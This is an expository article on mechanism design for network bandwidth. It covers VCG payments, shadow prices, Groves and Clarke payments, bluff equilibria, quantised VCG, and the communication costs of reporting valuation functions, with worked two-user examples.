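# Vickrey-Clarke-Groves and Kelly mechanisms for allocating network bandwidth

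## What makes it hard to give bandwidth to those who value it most?

A communication link can carry only so much data per second, and its users, who may be people, firms or programs, often want more than that in total. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism and Kelly's mechanism are two sets of rules for dividing a network's capacity and charging for it when only the users know what bandwidth is worth to them. Under VCG, named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, each user reports a value for every rate they might receive and pays for the loss their presence causes the others. Under Kelly's mechanism, proposed by the mathematician Frank Kelly in 1997, each user offers a sum of money and receives capacity in proportion to it.

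Both mechanisms belong to mechanism design, a branch of economics that looks for rules that will lead self-interested players to a desired outcome, even though each player has private information about their own preferences (Chremos and Malikopoulos, 2022, *Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering*). This reverses the approach of game theory, which starts from the rules and works out how such players will behave.

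Networks can divide capacity without knowing how much each sender values it. In the 1980s, unrestricted data transfer overloaded the early Internet so badly that links lost packets and useful throughput fell, an episode known as congestion collapse. Shakkottai and Srikant (2007), in *Network Optimization and Control*, trace the remedy to Van Jacobson's congestion control algorithm, which became part of the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) that computers still use to send data. They also point out that congestion control is a way of allocating resources, because slowing some senders down affects how much capacity each one gets. But a sender's rate under TCP depends on the congestion it meets, which is the same for an urgent transfer as for a non-urgent one. To give capacity to the senders who value it most, the network needs some measure of how much they value it.

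### One link

When R users share a single link of capacity C, user r receives a rate xᵣ, and the valuation function Uᵣ(xᵣ) gives the value of that rate to the user in money. In *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* (2004), Johari and Tsitsiklis assume that each valuation function is strictly increasing, smooth and concave, and most of the literature makes similar assumptions. Concave means that an extra unit of bandwidth never adds more value than the unit before it. This describes a file transfer fairly well, since it gains a lot from its first megabit per second and less from its fiftieth. Johari and Tsitsiklis call such traffic elastic, a term they take from Scott Shenker. His *Fundamental Design Issues for the Future Internet* (1995) used valuation functions of this kind, which he called utility functions, to discuss how the Internet should be built.

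The theory that follows assumes concave valuation functions, which excludes some kinds of traffic. For example, a voice call that needs 0.6 units of bandwidth to work, and gains nothing from more, has a valuation function with a step, which is not concave. If two such calls share a link of capacity 1, neither works under an even split, so the best the operator can do is serve one and turn the other away.

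Welfare is the sum of the users' values, and the efficient allocation is the one that solves

maximise U₁(x₁) + … + U_R(x_R), subject to x₁ + … + x_R ≤ C and every xᵣ ≥ 0.

A solution always exists, and there is only one if the valuation functions are strictly concave. To see what it looks like, suppose that two users both have positive rates and that a little more bandwidth would be worth 3 per unit to one and 2 per unit to the other. Moving a sliver of capacity from the second to the first raises welfare, so the allocation was not efficient. At an efficient allocation no such move can help, which means that every user with a positive rate has the same marginal value. Call this common value μ. A user who receives nothing must have a marginal value at zero of at most μ, or the operator should have given them something. In symbols:

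U′ᵣ(xᵣ) = μ if xᵣ > 0, and U′ᵣ(0) ≤ μ if xᵣ = 0.

With concave functions the converse holds too. Let x satisfy these conditions and use the whole link, and let y be any other feasible allocation. A concave function lies below its tangent, so going from x to y changes user r's value by at most U′ᵣ(xᵣ)(yᵣ − xᵣ), which is at most μ(yᵣ − xᵣ). Summed over the users, the change in welfare is at most μ times the change in total rate, which cannot be positive because x already fills the link. So y is no better than x.

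The number μ is the Lagrange multiplier of the capacity constraint, also called the shadow price of the link. It is the rate at which maximum welfare increases as the link's capacity increases.

The same small example is used for every mechanism. The link has capacity 1. User 1 has U₁(x) = 2√x and user 2 has U₂(x) = √x, so user 1 gets twice as much value at any given rate. The marginal values, 1/√x₁ and 1/(2√x₂), are equal when x₁ = 4x₂, so the efficient split is 0.8 and 0.2. Welfare is then 2√0.8 + √0.2 = √5, about 2.236, and the shadow price is 1/√0.8, about 1.118. An even split would give welfare of 2.121. Giving user 1 the whole link would give only 2, because user 2's first bit of bandwidth is worth more than user 1's last, even though user 1 values any given rate more.

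We can check the shadow price of 1.118 by raising capacity slightly. With capacity C, the same calculation gives a maximum welfare of √(5C). Raising C from 1 to 1.01 adds about 0.0112, close to 1.118 times 0.01.

### A network of links

Most traffic crosses several links, and a user gains nothing from bandwidth on one link without bandwidth on the rest. Yang and Hajek (2007), in *VCG-Kelly Mechanisms for Allocation of Divisible Goods*, give a simple version of the network model. Each user has one fixed route, which is a set of links, and needs the same rate on every link in it. Link j has capacity Cⱼ, and the rates of all users whose routes include it cannot total more than Cⱼ. The operator again maximises the sum of the users' values.

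Each link j now has its own shadow price μⱼ. At an efficient allocation, a user with a positive rate has a marginal value equal to the sum of the shadow prices along the user's route. If a user's rate is zero, the user's marginal value at zero is at most that sum. A link with spare capacity has a shadow price of zero because adding capacity there would not increase total value.

The shadow prices are summed because a user on a long route displaces somebody on every full link they cross. Suppose the example's valuation functions apply to two links in a row, each of capacity 1. One user with value 2√x needs both links, and each link also has a local user with value √x. If the long-route user receives x, each local user receives 1 − x, so each link's shadow price is 1/(2√(1 − x)) and their sum is 1/√(1 − x). Setting this equal to the long-route user's marginal value, 1/√x, gives x = 0.5. The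 user who should receive 0.8 of a single link should receive only half of each of two, because their traffic now takes capacity from two local users instead of one.

Yang and Hajek consider L links in a row, each with capacity 1. Each link has a local user who values rate x at x, and one other user needs all L links and values rate x at γx, where γ is less than L. With ten links and γ = 5, the long-route user values each unit of rate five times as much as any local user does, but the efficient allocation gives that user nothing because each unit of long-route traffic would displace ten units of local traffic.

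### Why the operator cannot simply ask

If the operator knew the users' valuation functions, allocating bandwidth to those who value it most would be a routine optimisation problem. Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms*, name two obstacles. First, the functions are private, and users may misreport them when they benefit from doing so. Second, the functions are infinite-dimensional, so a complete report would have to give a value for every possible rate, which no finite list of numbers can do for an arbitrary function. Even if users could report their functions in full, they could still misreport them.

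A user who pays mᵣ for a rate xᵣ cares about the payoff Uᵣ(xᵣ) − mᵣ, which is the value of the rate minus the payment. If the rate is worth 5 and the user pays 3, the payoff is 2. Economists call preferences of this form quasilinear. This form is based on the assumption that a unit of money matters equally to a user however much bandwidth they have. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2009) note in *Efficiency of Scalar-Parameterized Mechanisms* that communications papers tend to write "utility" and "payoff" where economists write "valuation" and "utility". Welfare excludes payments because they only move money from users to the operator.

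In *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, Nisan uses the sale of a single item to show how the two most natural schemes fail. If the seller gives the item free to whoever states the highest value, everyone exaggerates. If the winner pays the value they stated, an honest winner gains nothing, so everyone understates their value by an amount that depends on guesses about the others.

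The same thing happens with bandwidth. To set the second obstacle aside, suppose the operator already knows that both valuation functions in the example have the form a√x, and asks each user only for a. The true values are 2 for user 1 and 1 for user 2. The operator charges nothing and computes the efficient split for the reported values, which gives each user a share proportional to the square of their report. If user 1 is honest and user 2 reports 4, the split is 0.2 and 0.8 instead of the efficient 0.8 and 0.2. User 2's value doubles from 0.447 to 0.894, user 1's falls by half, and welfare drops from 2.236 to 1.789.

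User 1 will probably raise its report in response. A higher report always brings a larger share and is free, so the reports climb without limit. If the operator caps them at 10, both users report 10 and split the link evenly, and the operator learns nothing about either of them. The even split loses only about 5 percent of the welfare in this example. With a hundred users whose valuations are linear, only one of whom has any real use for the link, it would lose about 99 percent.

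A flat subscription fee does not help, because it lowers the payoff from every possible report by the same amount and so doesn't change which report is best. The payment has to depend on what users report, but charging them the full value they claim gives them a reason to understate it. In the example, an honest user 2 would pay 0.447 for a rate worth 0.447 and gain nothing. If user 2 reported 0.5 instead of 1 while user 1 still reported 2, user 2 would get a much smaller rate, about 0.059, but would pay only half of what it is worth and gain 0.121.

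### How users might behave

To judge a payment rule one has to predict what users will do under it, and the prediction depends on how much they know.

A dominant strategy is a bid that is best for a user whatever the others bid. Reporting 10 is a dominant strategy under the capped scheme with no payments, so a dominant strategy need not be honest. A mechanism is truthful if reporting the true valuation function is a dominant strategy. Predicting that users will play dominant strategies is the easiest kind of prediction to defend, since users need to know nothing about each other, but most games have no dominant strategies. Nisan remarks that the definition seems "too good to be true", but that it works here because the designer chooses the game.

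A Nash equilibrium is a weaker requirement. It is a set of bids from which no single user gains by changing their own bid. Suppose two users must each pick one of two identical links and will share a link equally if they pick the same one. Picking different links is a Nash equilibrium, because a user who switched would have to share. Neither link is a dominant choice, because the better one depends on which link the other user picked. Johari and Tsitsiklis stress in their 2009 paper that Nash equilibrium implicitly assumes that users know one another's payoff functions, which is a strong assumption for strangers on a network. Whether users could reach an equilibrium without that knowledge is a separate question.

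When a mechanism works through prices, it also matters whether users consider their own effect on the price. A household buying electricity is a price-taking user because it treats the price as fixed, while a smelter that uses a tenth of a region's power is price-anticipating because it knows that its own demand raises the price. *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* (2026) distinguishes price anticipators, who know the allocation rule, from price takers, who don't. But a user who knows the rule may still be too small for its effect on the price to matter.

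This distinction determines whether a simple price can allocate the link efficiently. A price-taking user facing a price p per unit buys until U′ᵣ(xᵣ) = p, which is the optimality condition with p in place of μ. At a price of 1.118, user 1 would choose 0.8 and user 2 would choose 0.2. The link would be exactly full and the allocation efficient, without either user revealing a valuation function. The operator does not know that 1.118 is the right price, but could start at any price and adjust it until demand matched capacity.

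Suppose user 1 anticipates the adjustment and asks for 0.6 whatever the price, while user 2 still takes prices as given. The price must then fall to about 0.791 for user 2 to take the remaining 0.4. User 1's value drops from 1.789 to 1.549, but the payment drops further, from 0.894 to 0.474, so the payoff rises from 0.894 to 1.075. Welfare falls to 2.182. User 1, a large buyer, gains by buying less to keep the price down, without telling a lie that anyone could catch.

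The usual measure of such losses is the efficiency ratio, which is welfare at an equilibrium divided by the greatest possible welfare. Under the capped scheme, where both users report 10, it is 2.121/2.236, or about 0.95. A single example proves little about a mechanism because the operator does not know which users will turn up. Johari and Tsitsiklis therefore take the lowest ratio over every capacity, every number of users from two upwards and every set of valuation functions that meets their assumptions. They count this lowest ratio as zero if some case has no equilibrium. Many papers, including one by Caragiannis and colleagues, invert the ratio and call the worst case the price of anarchy, so a guarantee of 80 percent of the greatest welfare becomes a price of anarchy of 1.25.

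## How does the VCG mechanism make truth-telling the best policy?

When bandwidth is free, users exaggerate its value to them, and when they have to pay the value they claim, they understate it. Under VCG, a user's report affects how much bandwidth they get, and they pay for what the other users lose as a result. That payment is calculated from the other users' reports.

### The two rules

Each user r sends the operator a valuation function Wᵣ, which may differ from the true function Uᵣ. The operator's allocation rule is to treat the reports as true and choose the feasible allocation x that maximises W₁(x₁) + … + W_R(x_R).

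To work out user r's payment, the operator solves the problem a second time as if user r were absent. Let Oᵣ(x) be the total value that the others report for their rates under the chosen allocation, and let Oᵣ* be the highest total they could have had without user r. The payment is the difference:

mᵣ = Oᵣ* − Oᵣ(x).

If both users in the two-user example report honestly, the operator gives 0.8 of the link to user 1 and 0.2 to user 2. Without user 1, user 2 would get the whole link, which it values at 1. Its 0.2 share is worth only 0.447 to it, so user 1 pays the difference of 0.553. Without user 2, user 1 would get a value of 2 from the whole link. It gets 1.789 from its 0.8 share, so user 2 pays 0.211.

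| | Rate | Value | Payment | Unit price | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0.8 | 1.789 | 0.553 | 0.69 | 1.236 |
| User 2 | 0.2 | 0.447 | 0.211 | 1.06 | 0.236 |

The lies that were profitable before no longer are. If user 2 reports 4√x instead of √x, user 2's rate rises to 0.8, as it did when bandwidth was free, but user 2 must now pay the 1.106 that user 1 loses, which is more than the 0.894 the rate is worth to user 2. If user 2 reports 0.5√x, the payment falls to 0.060, but the rate falls to 0.059 and the payoff to 0.183, below the 0.236 that user 2 gets by reporting honestly.

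### Why no lie can pay

To prove this for every possible lie, fix the other users' reports, whether or not they are honest. User r's payoff is

Uᵣ(xᵣ) − mᵣ.

Substituting the payment rule gives

[Uᵣ(xᵣ) + Oᵣ(x)] − Oᵣ*.

User r cannot affect the last term, because the operator computes it from the others' reports alone. So user r wants the allocation that maximises the bracket, which is user r's true value plus the others' reported values. The operator maximises Wᵣ(xᵣ) + Oᵣ(x), which equals the bracket if Wᵣ = Uᵣ. An honest report therefore makes the operator choose the feasible allocation that is best for user r, and no other report can lead to a better one. Since this holds whatever the others report, honesty is a dominant strategy, and if everyone is honest the allocation is efficient.

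The proof does not require concave utilities, so it also covers the two voice calls that each need 0.6 of a link of capacity 1. If the calls are worth 3 and 2 to their users, the operator serves the first and charges 2, the value of the call it displaced. This is the second-price auction that Vickrey proposed in 1961, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. But the proof requires the operator to find the true maximum. If the operator uses an approximate solution, a user may be able to get it to choose a better one by lying.

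### Groves payments and Clarke's choice

The proof would work just as well if the operator replaced Oᵣ* with any other quantity hᵣ that user r cannot influence. Payments of the form

mᵣ = hᵣ − Oᵣ(x)

are called Groves payments. The simplest choice is hᵣ = 0, which means that the operator pays each user the total value that the others report. In the example, user 1 would receive 0.447 and user 2 would receive 1.789. Each would have a payoff of 2.236, the whole welfare of the link, and the operator would be out of pocket by the same amount.

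Clarke's choice, hᵣ = Oᵣ*, ensures that no honest user with a non-negative valuation function ends with a loss. An honest user's payoff is the maximum of Uᵣ(xᵣ) + Oᵣ(x), minus Oᵣ*. That maximum is at least Oᵣ*, because the operator could always give user r nothing and the others their best allocation. The user's payment cannot be negative either, because the others can do no better with user r present than without. A dishonest user can lose, and user 2 would have lost 0.211 by reporting 4√x.

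The lecture notes *Uniqueness of the VCG Mechanism* derive Clarke's choice from these two properties. Suppose user r has no use for bandwidth and says so. User r gets nothing, the others get Oᵣ*, and user r's payment is hᵣ − Oᵣ*. If the payment is positive, user r loses by taking part, and if it is negative, the operator pays a user who gets no bandwidth. So hᵣ must equal Oᵣ*. Because hᵣ cannot depend on user r's own report, it must also equal Oᵣ* when user r does want bandwidth.

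### Why users pay different unit prices

User 2 pays about 50% more per unit than user 1 for capacity on the same link. Dividing the link into five slices of 0.2 shows why. User 2's first slice is worth 0.447, and the next four add 0.185, 0.142, 0.120 and 0.106. Each slice is worth twice as much to user 1: 0.894, 0.370, 0.284, 0.240 and 0.211. The slices go to the five highest of these ten values, so user 1 gets four and user 2 gets one.

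In Vickrey's auction for several identical units, a bidder who wins k units pays the k highest losing bids among the rivals (Blume, Heidhues and colleagues, 2006, *All Nash Equilibria of the Multi-Unit Vickrey Auction*). User 1 therefore pays the sum of user 2's bids for the four slices that user 2 lost, which is 0.185 + 0.142 + 0.120 + 0.106 = 0.553. User 2 pays user 1's bid for the one slice that user 1 lost, which is 0.211. These are the VCG payments. User 1 pays less per slice on average because its payment covers slices that user 2 hardly wanted, whereas user 2 takes its only slice from a user who values all of them more highly.

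As the slices get thinner, the price per unit of each slice approaches the marginal value of the user who gives it up. User 1's first slice costs 0.5 per unit, which is user 2's marginal value if it had the whole link, and the price rises to 1.118 as user 1's rate approaches 0.8. User 2's first slice costs 1 per unit, and the price again rises to 1.118. So both users pay the shadow price for their last slice and less for the earlier ones. With concave valuation functions, a user's unit price can therefore never exceed the shadow price.

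### Paying for every link on a route

Yang and Hajek apply the same two rules to a network, where the only change is that the allocation must respect the capacity of every link. In the earlier case of two links in a row, one user with value 2√x needs both links, and each link has a local user with value √x. The efficient allocation gives everyone a rate of 0.5. Without the long-route user, each local user would have a whole link, worth 1, instead of half a link, worth 0.707. The long-route user therefore pays 0.293 for the loss on each link, or 0.586 in total. The unit price is 1.17, compared with 1.41 for the sum of the two shadow prices.

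A local user's payment also depends on both links, although the user's own traffic crosses only one. If the local user on the first link left, the long-route user's allocation would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, and its utility would rise by 0.375. But the allocation of the local user on the second link would fall from 0.5 to 0.2, and that user would lose 0.260 in utility. The local user on the first link pays only the difference, 0.115, because limiting the long-route user also helps the local user on the second link.

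### Could a different payment rule do the same?

The next two sections discuss drawbacks of VCG, including the size of the reports and the low revenue. For the most part, though, no other payment rule keeps both efficiency and dominant-strategy honesty.

Green and Laffont (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that every mechanism with both properties uses Groves payments. Their proof requires the set of possible valuation functions to include at least every continuous function of the collective decision. Bandwidth users' valuations do not meet this condition, because each user cares only about their own rate and always prefers more.

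Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, reached the same conclusion under a much weaker condition, that the set of possible functions is smoothly connected. Roughly, this means that any function in the set can change smoothly into any other without leaving the set. Every convex set qualifies, because a weighted average of two functions moves gradually from one to the other as the weights change. A weighted average of two increasing concave functions is also increasing and concave, so the result applies to bandwidth allocation. It applies even when the operator knows that a user's function has the form a√x and has to learn only a, provided that a can take any value in some interval.

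The last case shows why the result holds. Suppose the operator adds a charge g(a) to a user's Groves payment, where a is the user's own report. The bracket in the dominance proof is at its maximum at the honest report, so a small lie of size δ lowers it only by something of the order of δ². If g sloped up or down at that point, a lie in the direction that reduces the charge would save an amount proportional to δ, which exceeds the loss when δ is small enough. So g must have zero slope everywhere, which makes it a constant that the operator could have included in hᵣ from the start.

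The argument fails if the possible functions are separate points. Suppose the operator knows that user 2's function is either √x or 2√x, and user 1 reports 2√x. If user 2's true function is 2√x, user 2 gets a payoff of 0.828 by reporting it and 0.683 by reporting √x. The operator could add a surcharge of 0.1 to the higher report and honesty would still be best. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design* works out how much an operator can earn in such cases, using a generalisation of Groves payments. Holmström's counterexample uses functions with a kink, where even a small lie reduces the user's payoff in proportion to its size, so the operator can add an extra charge there too.

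Research on separate points of this kind is recent. According to *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design* (2025), earlier work on efficient mechanisms of this type considered only connected sets.

Holmström regarded his theorem as bad news because Groves payments have undesirable properties, notably that they need not sum to zero, and restricting the valuation functions does not usually avoid the problem. A bandwidth operator that insists on efficiency and dominant-strategy honesty can choose only hᵣ, and the wish to avoid both losses and subsidies determines that choice too. Anyone who wants shorter reports or a uniform price has to give up either efficiency or dominant-strategy honesty.

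Honesty is also harder to secure when users' needs change over time and the operator allocates bandwidth repeatedly. Yoon (2021), in *The Uniqueness of Dynamic Groves Mechanisms on Restricted Domains*, extends the uniqueness results to this setting but notes that honesty can no longer be a dominant strategy, because today's reports affect future payoffs. Honesty is still a best reply if the other users are honest.

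### Equilibria in which users lie

Even in a single round, truth-telling may not be a user's only best reply to the others' reports, so VCG has other Nash equilibria, some of them very inefficient. Suppose a link has one unit of bandwidth, and user 1 values bandwidth at 2 per unit while user 2 values it at 1 per unit. The efficient allocation gives user 1 the whole link. But if user 2 reports a value of 10 per unit and user 1 reports 0, user 2 gets the link and pays nothing. User 1 could win the link only by reporting more than 10, and would then pay 10 for a link worth 2. Neither user gains by changing their report, yet welfare is 1 instead of 2. If the link were worth only 0.01 to user 2, the same reports would still be an equilibrium, with an efficiency ratio of 0.005. User 2's value can be arbitrarily small, so the worst-case ratio over all Nash equilibria is zero.

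Johari and Tsitsiklis call this kind of overbidding a "bluff" and show that it also arises when bids are single numbers. In the running example, user 1 always wants some bandwidth, because the marginal value of the first bit is unlimited, but a bluff can still greatly reduce welfare. Suppose user 2 reports 10 per unit, and user 1 reports 20 per unit for the first 0.01 and nothing beyond that. User 1 gets 0.01 of the link and pays 0.1, user 2 gets the rest for free, and welfare is 1.195 instead of 2.236. User 1 would have to pay 10 per unit for more bandwidth, which is more than it is worth to that user.

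These equilibria are consistent with the dominance proof. In this one, either user could switch to an honest report without changing their own payoff. But if user 1 did so, user 2's bill would rise from 0 to 1.8, for a rate worth 0.995. A user who is unsure what the others will do is therefore safer reporting honestly. VCG does not guarantee that every Nash equilibrium is efficient, so its full efficiency depends on users choosing the dominant strategy.

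Limiting what users can report may remove the bad equilibria. Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, study a divisible good that each user values at θ times a known concave function, so users report only θ. They find that one user can exaggerate and take everything while the others report very little, unless the first sliver of the good is always worth more to the user with the lowest θ than the last sliver is to the user with the highest. Functions of the form a√x meet this condition. If the operator accepts only reports of that form, where a > 0, any lie changes the user's rate and lowers the payoff, so honesty is the only equilibrium. This works only if the operator already knows the shape of the users' functions.

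A minimum price is another possible remedy. Blume and colleagues examine Vickrey's auction for identical units with at least three bidders, who know only the probabilities of one another's valuations. In every equilibrium except the honest one, a bidder has some chance of winning a unit for nothing. Any positive reserve price eliminates these equilibria, and bidders then report honestly on every unit worth more than the reserve. The result depends on bidders being uncertain about one another's valuations. In the linear example, where the users know each other's values, a reserve price of 0.1 would not stop the bluff, because user 2 would pay 0.1 for a link worth 1 to them, and user 1 would still have to pay 10 to win it.

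Experiments suggest that bad equilibria matter in practice. According to Bochet (2023), Cason and colleagues (2006) compared two mechanisms that both made honesty a dominant strategy, only one of which had bad Nash equilibria. Participants using the mechanism with bad equilibria got stuck in them and played a dominant strategy barely half the time, much less often than participants using the other mechanism.

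## What does it take to report a whole valuation function?

The valuation function that VCG requires may be too long to send, the user may not know it, and the user may not want the operator to have it. Solving one of these problems may not help with the others.

### Sending the function

Suppose user 2, whose function is √x, reports its value at rates of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The operator still cannot tell √x from the function that joins those points with straight lines, even though √x is 0.316 at a rate of 0.1 and the other function is only 0.2. More points narrow the gap but never close it, and no other finite list of numbers can close it either. Concave functions made of k straight pieces take k numbers to tell apart, one for each slope, and k has no upper limit.

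A sender can seemingly get around this by packing two numbers into one, alternating their digits so that 0.40 and 0.00 become 0.4000. Nisan and Segal (2006) call this "smuggling" in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* and rule it out because a tiny error in the message can change its meaning completely. If 0.4000 arrives as 0.3999, the receiver reads 0.39 and 0.99.

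In practice the operator would use an approximation. Each user would report its value at k evenly spaced rates, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1. The operator would join these points with straight lines and choose the allocation that maximizes the interpolated welfare. A concave function never lies below these lines, so true welfare at the chosen allocation is at least the interpolated welfare there, which is at least the interpolated welfare at the efficient allocation. The welfare lost is therefore at most the sum of the gaps between the true and interpolated functions at the efficient allocation. If a user's marginal value changes by at most B per unit of rate, that user's gap is at most B/(8k²), so doubling k cuts the bound to a quarter.

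In the two-user example the loss soon becomes small:

| Values reported per user | Split | Welfare | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 2.000 | 10.6% |
| 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.121 | 5.1% |
| 3 | 0.667 and 0.333 | 2.210 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 2.232 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 2.236 | 0 |

With four values, the bound is 0.050 and the actual loss is 0.004. Adding more values does not always reduce the loss. With seven, it is back up to 0.3 percent, because no multiple of 1/7 is as close to 0.8 as 0.75 is.

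### Dividing the link into slices

Every split in the table uses only rates that the users have valued, because when the interpolated functions are straight between the reported points, there is always a best allocation at those points. Interpolating is therefore equivalent to cutting the link into k equal slices and giving each slice to whoever bids most for it. Ge and Berry (2018) proposed this mechanism in *Dominant Strategy Allocation of Divisible Network Resources with Limited Information Exchange* and called it quantised VCG.

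Truthful reporting remains a dominant strategy because the operator awards only rates whose value the user has stated exactly. The proof for full VCG applies unchanged to the shorter list of allocations. If the operator instead drew a smooth curve through the reported points and awarded a rate between them, such as 0.23, a user could gain by misreporting its values to bring the curve closer to its true valuation.

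Ge and Berry (2019), in *Quantized VCG Mechanisms for Polymatroid Environments*, give the guarantee for a single link. With R users and k slices, the efficiency ratio is always at least

k/(k + R − 1).

To see why, suppose we round each user's efficient rate up to a whole number of slices. This adds less than one slice per user, so the total is at most k + R − 1 slices, worth at least the greatest possible welfare. The k most valuable of these slices account for at least k/(k + R − 1) of the total value, and they form a possible allocation because each user's later slices are worth no more than its earlier ones.

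The worst case is a link with one large user and R − 1 tiny ones. Suppose the link is divided into k slices, and the large user values each slice at 1/k, or 1 for the whole link. Each tiny user needs only a sliver of bandwidth, which it also values at 1/k. The efficient allocation serves everyone and achieves welfare of about 1 + (R − 1)/k. Under quantised VCG, serving a tiny user takes a whole slice from the large user, who values it just as much, so welfare never exceeds 1. With 100 users, guaranteeing 90 percent of the efficient welfare requires 891 slices, so each user must report 891 numbers. These take up only a few kilobytes, but a person would find it hard to come up with 891 meaningful values.

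Each of those numbers could have endless digits, so Ge and Berry also round the bids to multiples of a small unit of money. With rounding, users no longer have dominant strategies, only ε-dominant ones, which means that no other report could gain a user more than ε, whatever the other users do. If marginal values lie between 1 and 2 per unit of capacity, ε is 0.01 and there are ten slices, each user sends about 66 bits. A user who rounds every bid down can't lose money, but one who rounds up may lose as much as ε.

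Slicing a network takes more care. Ge and Berry give an example in which each of two users can receive at most 0.6 and the two together at most 1. If the operator divides capacity into thirds, neither user can have two of them, so a third of the capacity goes unused and the efficiency ratio drops to 0.63. Dividing it into tenths would allow the efficient split of 0.6 and 0.4. They show how many slices are enough to avoid this problem for a class of capacity limits called polymatroids. Their welfare guarantee depends on how much marginal values can vary. With ten users, if the highest marginal value is at most twice the lowest, 50 slices guarantee 85 percent of the greatest possible welfare and 100 slices guarantee 92 percent, but if marginal values can be close to zero, the guarantee falls towards 18 percent for any given number of slices.

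Polymatroids also exclude some simple networks. In a polymatroid, every allocation that leaves no room for more traffic has the same total rate. Two links of capacity 1 in a row fail this condition, because one long-route user can fill both at a total rate of 1, while two local users fill them at a total rate of 2. An operator could still slice such a network and run VCG on the slices, but this guarantee would not apply.

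### When value depends on more than rate

So far a user's value has depended on one number. If it also depends on delay, a user who considers ten rates and ten levels of delay has 100 combinations to value. A user who can send traffic over two routes that are not interchangeable, with eleven possible rates on each (counting zero), has 120 combinations to value besides receiving nothing. With the same eleven rates possible in each of 24 hourly time slots, there are about 10²⁵ combinations.

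Some users can report far fewer numbers. The value of an overnight backup may depend only on the total data sent, so the report is again a function of one variable. If the value of bandwidth in each hour doesn't depend on the other hours, the user can report 24 separate functions with ten values each, or 240 numbers. The report becomes enormous when the value of bandwidth in one hour depends on what the user has in the others, as it does for a job that is useless unless it finishes.

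Nisan and Segal study the extreme case of L separate items that users may value in any combination. A full report has 2ᴸ − 1 values, which is more than a billion for 30 items. They show that with two users and 40 items, a mechanism would need about 16 gigabytes of data to guarantee a larger share of the maximum welfare than selling everything as one bundle does. They calculate that a typist would need 164 years to enter that much data. This is the worst case over all valuations that never fall when a user receives more. Even with diminishing returns, the data needed for exact efficiency can grow exponentially with the number of items. But if the items are substitutes in a suitably strong sense, one price per item is enough to support an efficient allocation.

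### Knowing the function

A company that has always had a 100-megabit connection can probably say what losing a tenth of it would cost, but it has much less idea what a gigabit connection would be worth, because it would have to imagine how it would use the extra capacity.

VCG needs these unfamiliar values even when the user receives a small rate. In the example, user 2 receives 0.2 of the link, but the operator uses user 2's value for the whole link to calculate user 1's payment. Suppose user 2 knows its value for rates up to 0.2 and guesses that each further unit is worth 1.1. This guess is just below the shadow price of 1.118, so the allocation does not change, but user 1's payment rises from 0.553 to 0.88. User 2's own rate and payment stay the same, so it has no financial reason to guess more carefully, even though honesty is a dominant strategy.

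### Disclosing the function

The operator could produce the same error on purpose. Once it has both reports, it can alter user 2's values for rates above 0.2 and charge user 1 an extra 0.33, and user 1 could not tell. *An Efficient Ascending-Bid Auction for Multiple Objects* (Ausubel, 2004) describes this kind of cheating with a spectrum licence worth $1 billion to the highest bidder and $100 million to the next. After opening the sealed bids, the auctioneer could ask a friend to put their name on a false bid of $997 million.

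Even an honest operator can exploit what it learns from the reports. After one round of VCG, it knows that user 1 paid 0.553 for a rate worth 1.789 to that user, and it could set a much higher fixed price the following month. Ausubel also mentions later negotiations with equipment suppliers, who would bargain harder with a licence holder if they knew it valued the licence at $1 billion. A user who expects the operator to use the report later may therefore have good reason to lie. Encrypting the report in transit doesn't prevent this, because the operator can still read it.

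### The least communication that would be enough

If users were honest and had concave valuation functions, a single price would be enough to prove that an allocation is efficient. In the example, the two users only need to confirm that they would buy 0.8 and 0.2 at the shadow price of 1.118.

Nisan and Segal prove that any exchange of messages that establishes an efficient allocation must also reveal prices that support it, although these may differ between users and need not be proportional to quantity. When a set of messages proves a split efficient, each user could still have any of several valuation functions consistent with those messages, and the split must be efficient for every combination of them. The extra charge to a user for moving to another rate can then be set to the most that any of that user's possible functions would gain from the move, so that no user gains by moving.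 The charges for any alternative split cannot add up to more than zero, since otherwise some combination of possible functions would make that split better. The charges are therefore supporting prices, and anyone who saw the messages could work them out.

Without concavity, the prices can be as complicated as the valuation functions. Let user 1's function be √x and user 2's be 1 − √(1 − x), which is convex. Every split of the link then gives welfare of 1. If user 1's value were slightly higher at any one rate, the split giving user 1 that rate would yield more welfare than any other. So proving that a split is efficient requires messages that specify user 1's function at every rate, which no finite list can do.

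Even then, approximate efficiency requires far less communication. Suppose there are 1,000 identical units and each user rounds its values to multiples of one twentieth of the maximum. Each user then needs to report only the quantities at which its rounded value goes up. There are at most 20 of these, and each takes 10 bits. Nisan and Segal show that for any fixed margin of error, the number of bits per user grows only with the logarithm of the number of units.

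These results assume that users follow instructions. Reiter and Reichelstein (1988), in *Game Forms with Minimal Message Spaces*, ask how much more communication is needed when users act in their own interest and the designer wants the outcomes of a competitive market to be Nash equilibria. For n users and l commodities, they find that the smallest possible message space has a dimension of roughly

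n(l − 1) + l/(n − 1).

If the two commodities are money and bandwidth on one link, this is n + 2/(n − 1), or about 100.02 for 100 users. A price and 99 rates already make 100 numbers, and the capacity determines the last rate. So accounting for self-interest adds very little to the size of the message if the designer accepts Nash equilibrium. Johari and Tsitsiklis likewise use surrogate valuation functions to construct mechanisms in which each user submits one number and the Nash equilibria are fully efficient.

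Lahaie and Parkes (2008), in *On the Communication Requirements of Verifying the VCG Outcome*, consider l identical units and n users whose marginal values never rise. One number is enough to verify an efficient allocation, but verifying the VCG payments as well takes at least min(l, n − 1) numbers. In their example, user 1 values every unit at 1, and each of the other users wants a single unit and values it at less than 1. A price of 1 is enough to verify that user 1 should get everything. But user 1's payment is the sum of the values that the others lose, and each of them has to confirm a different number.

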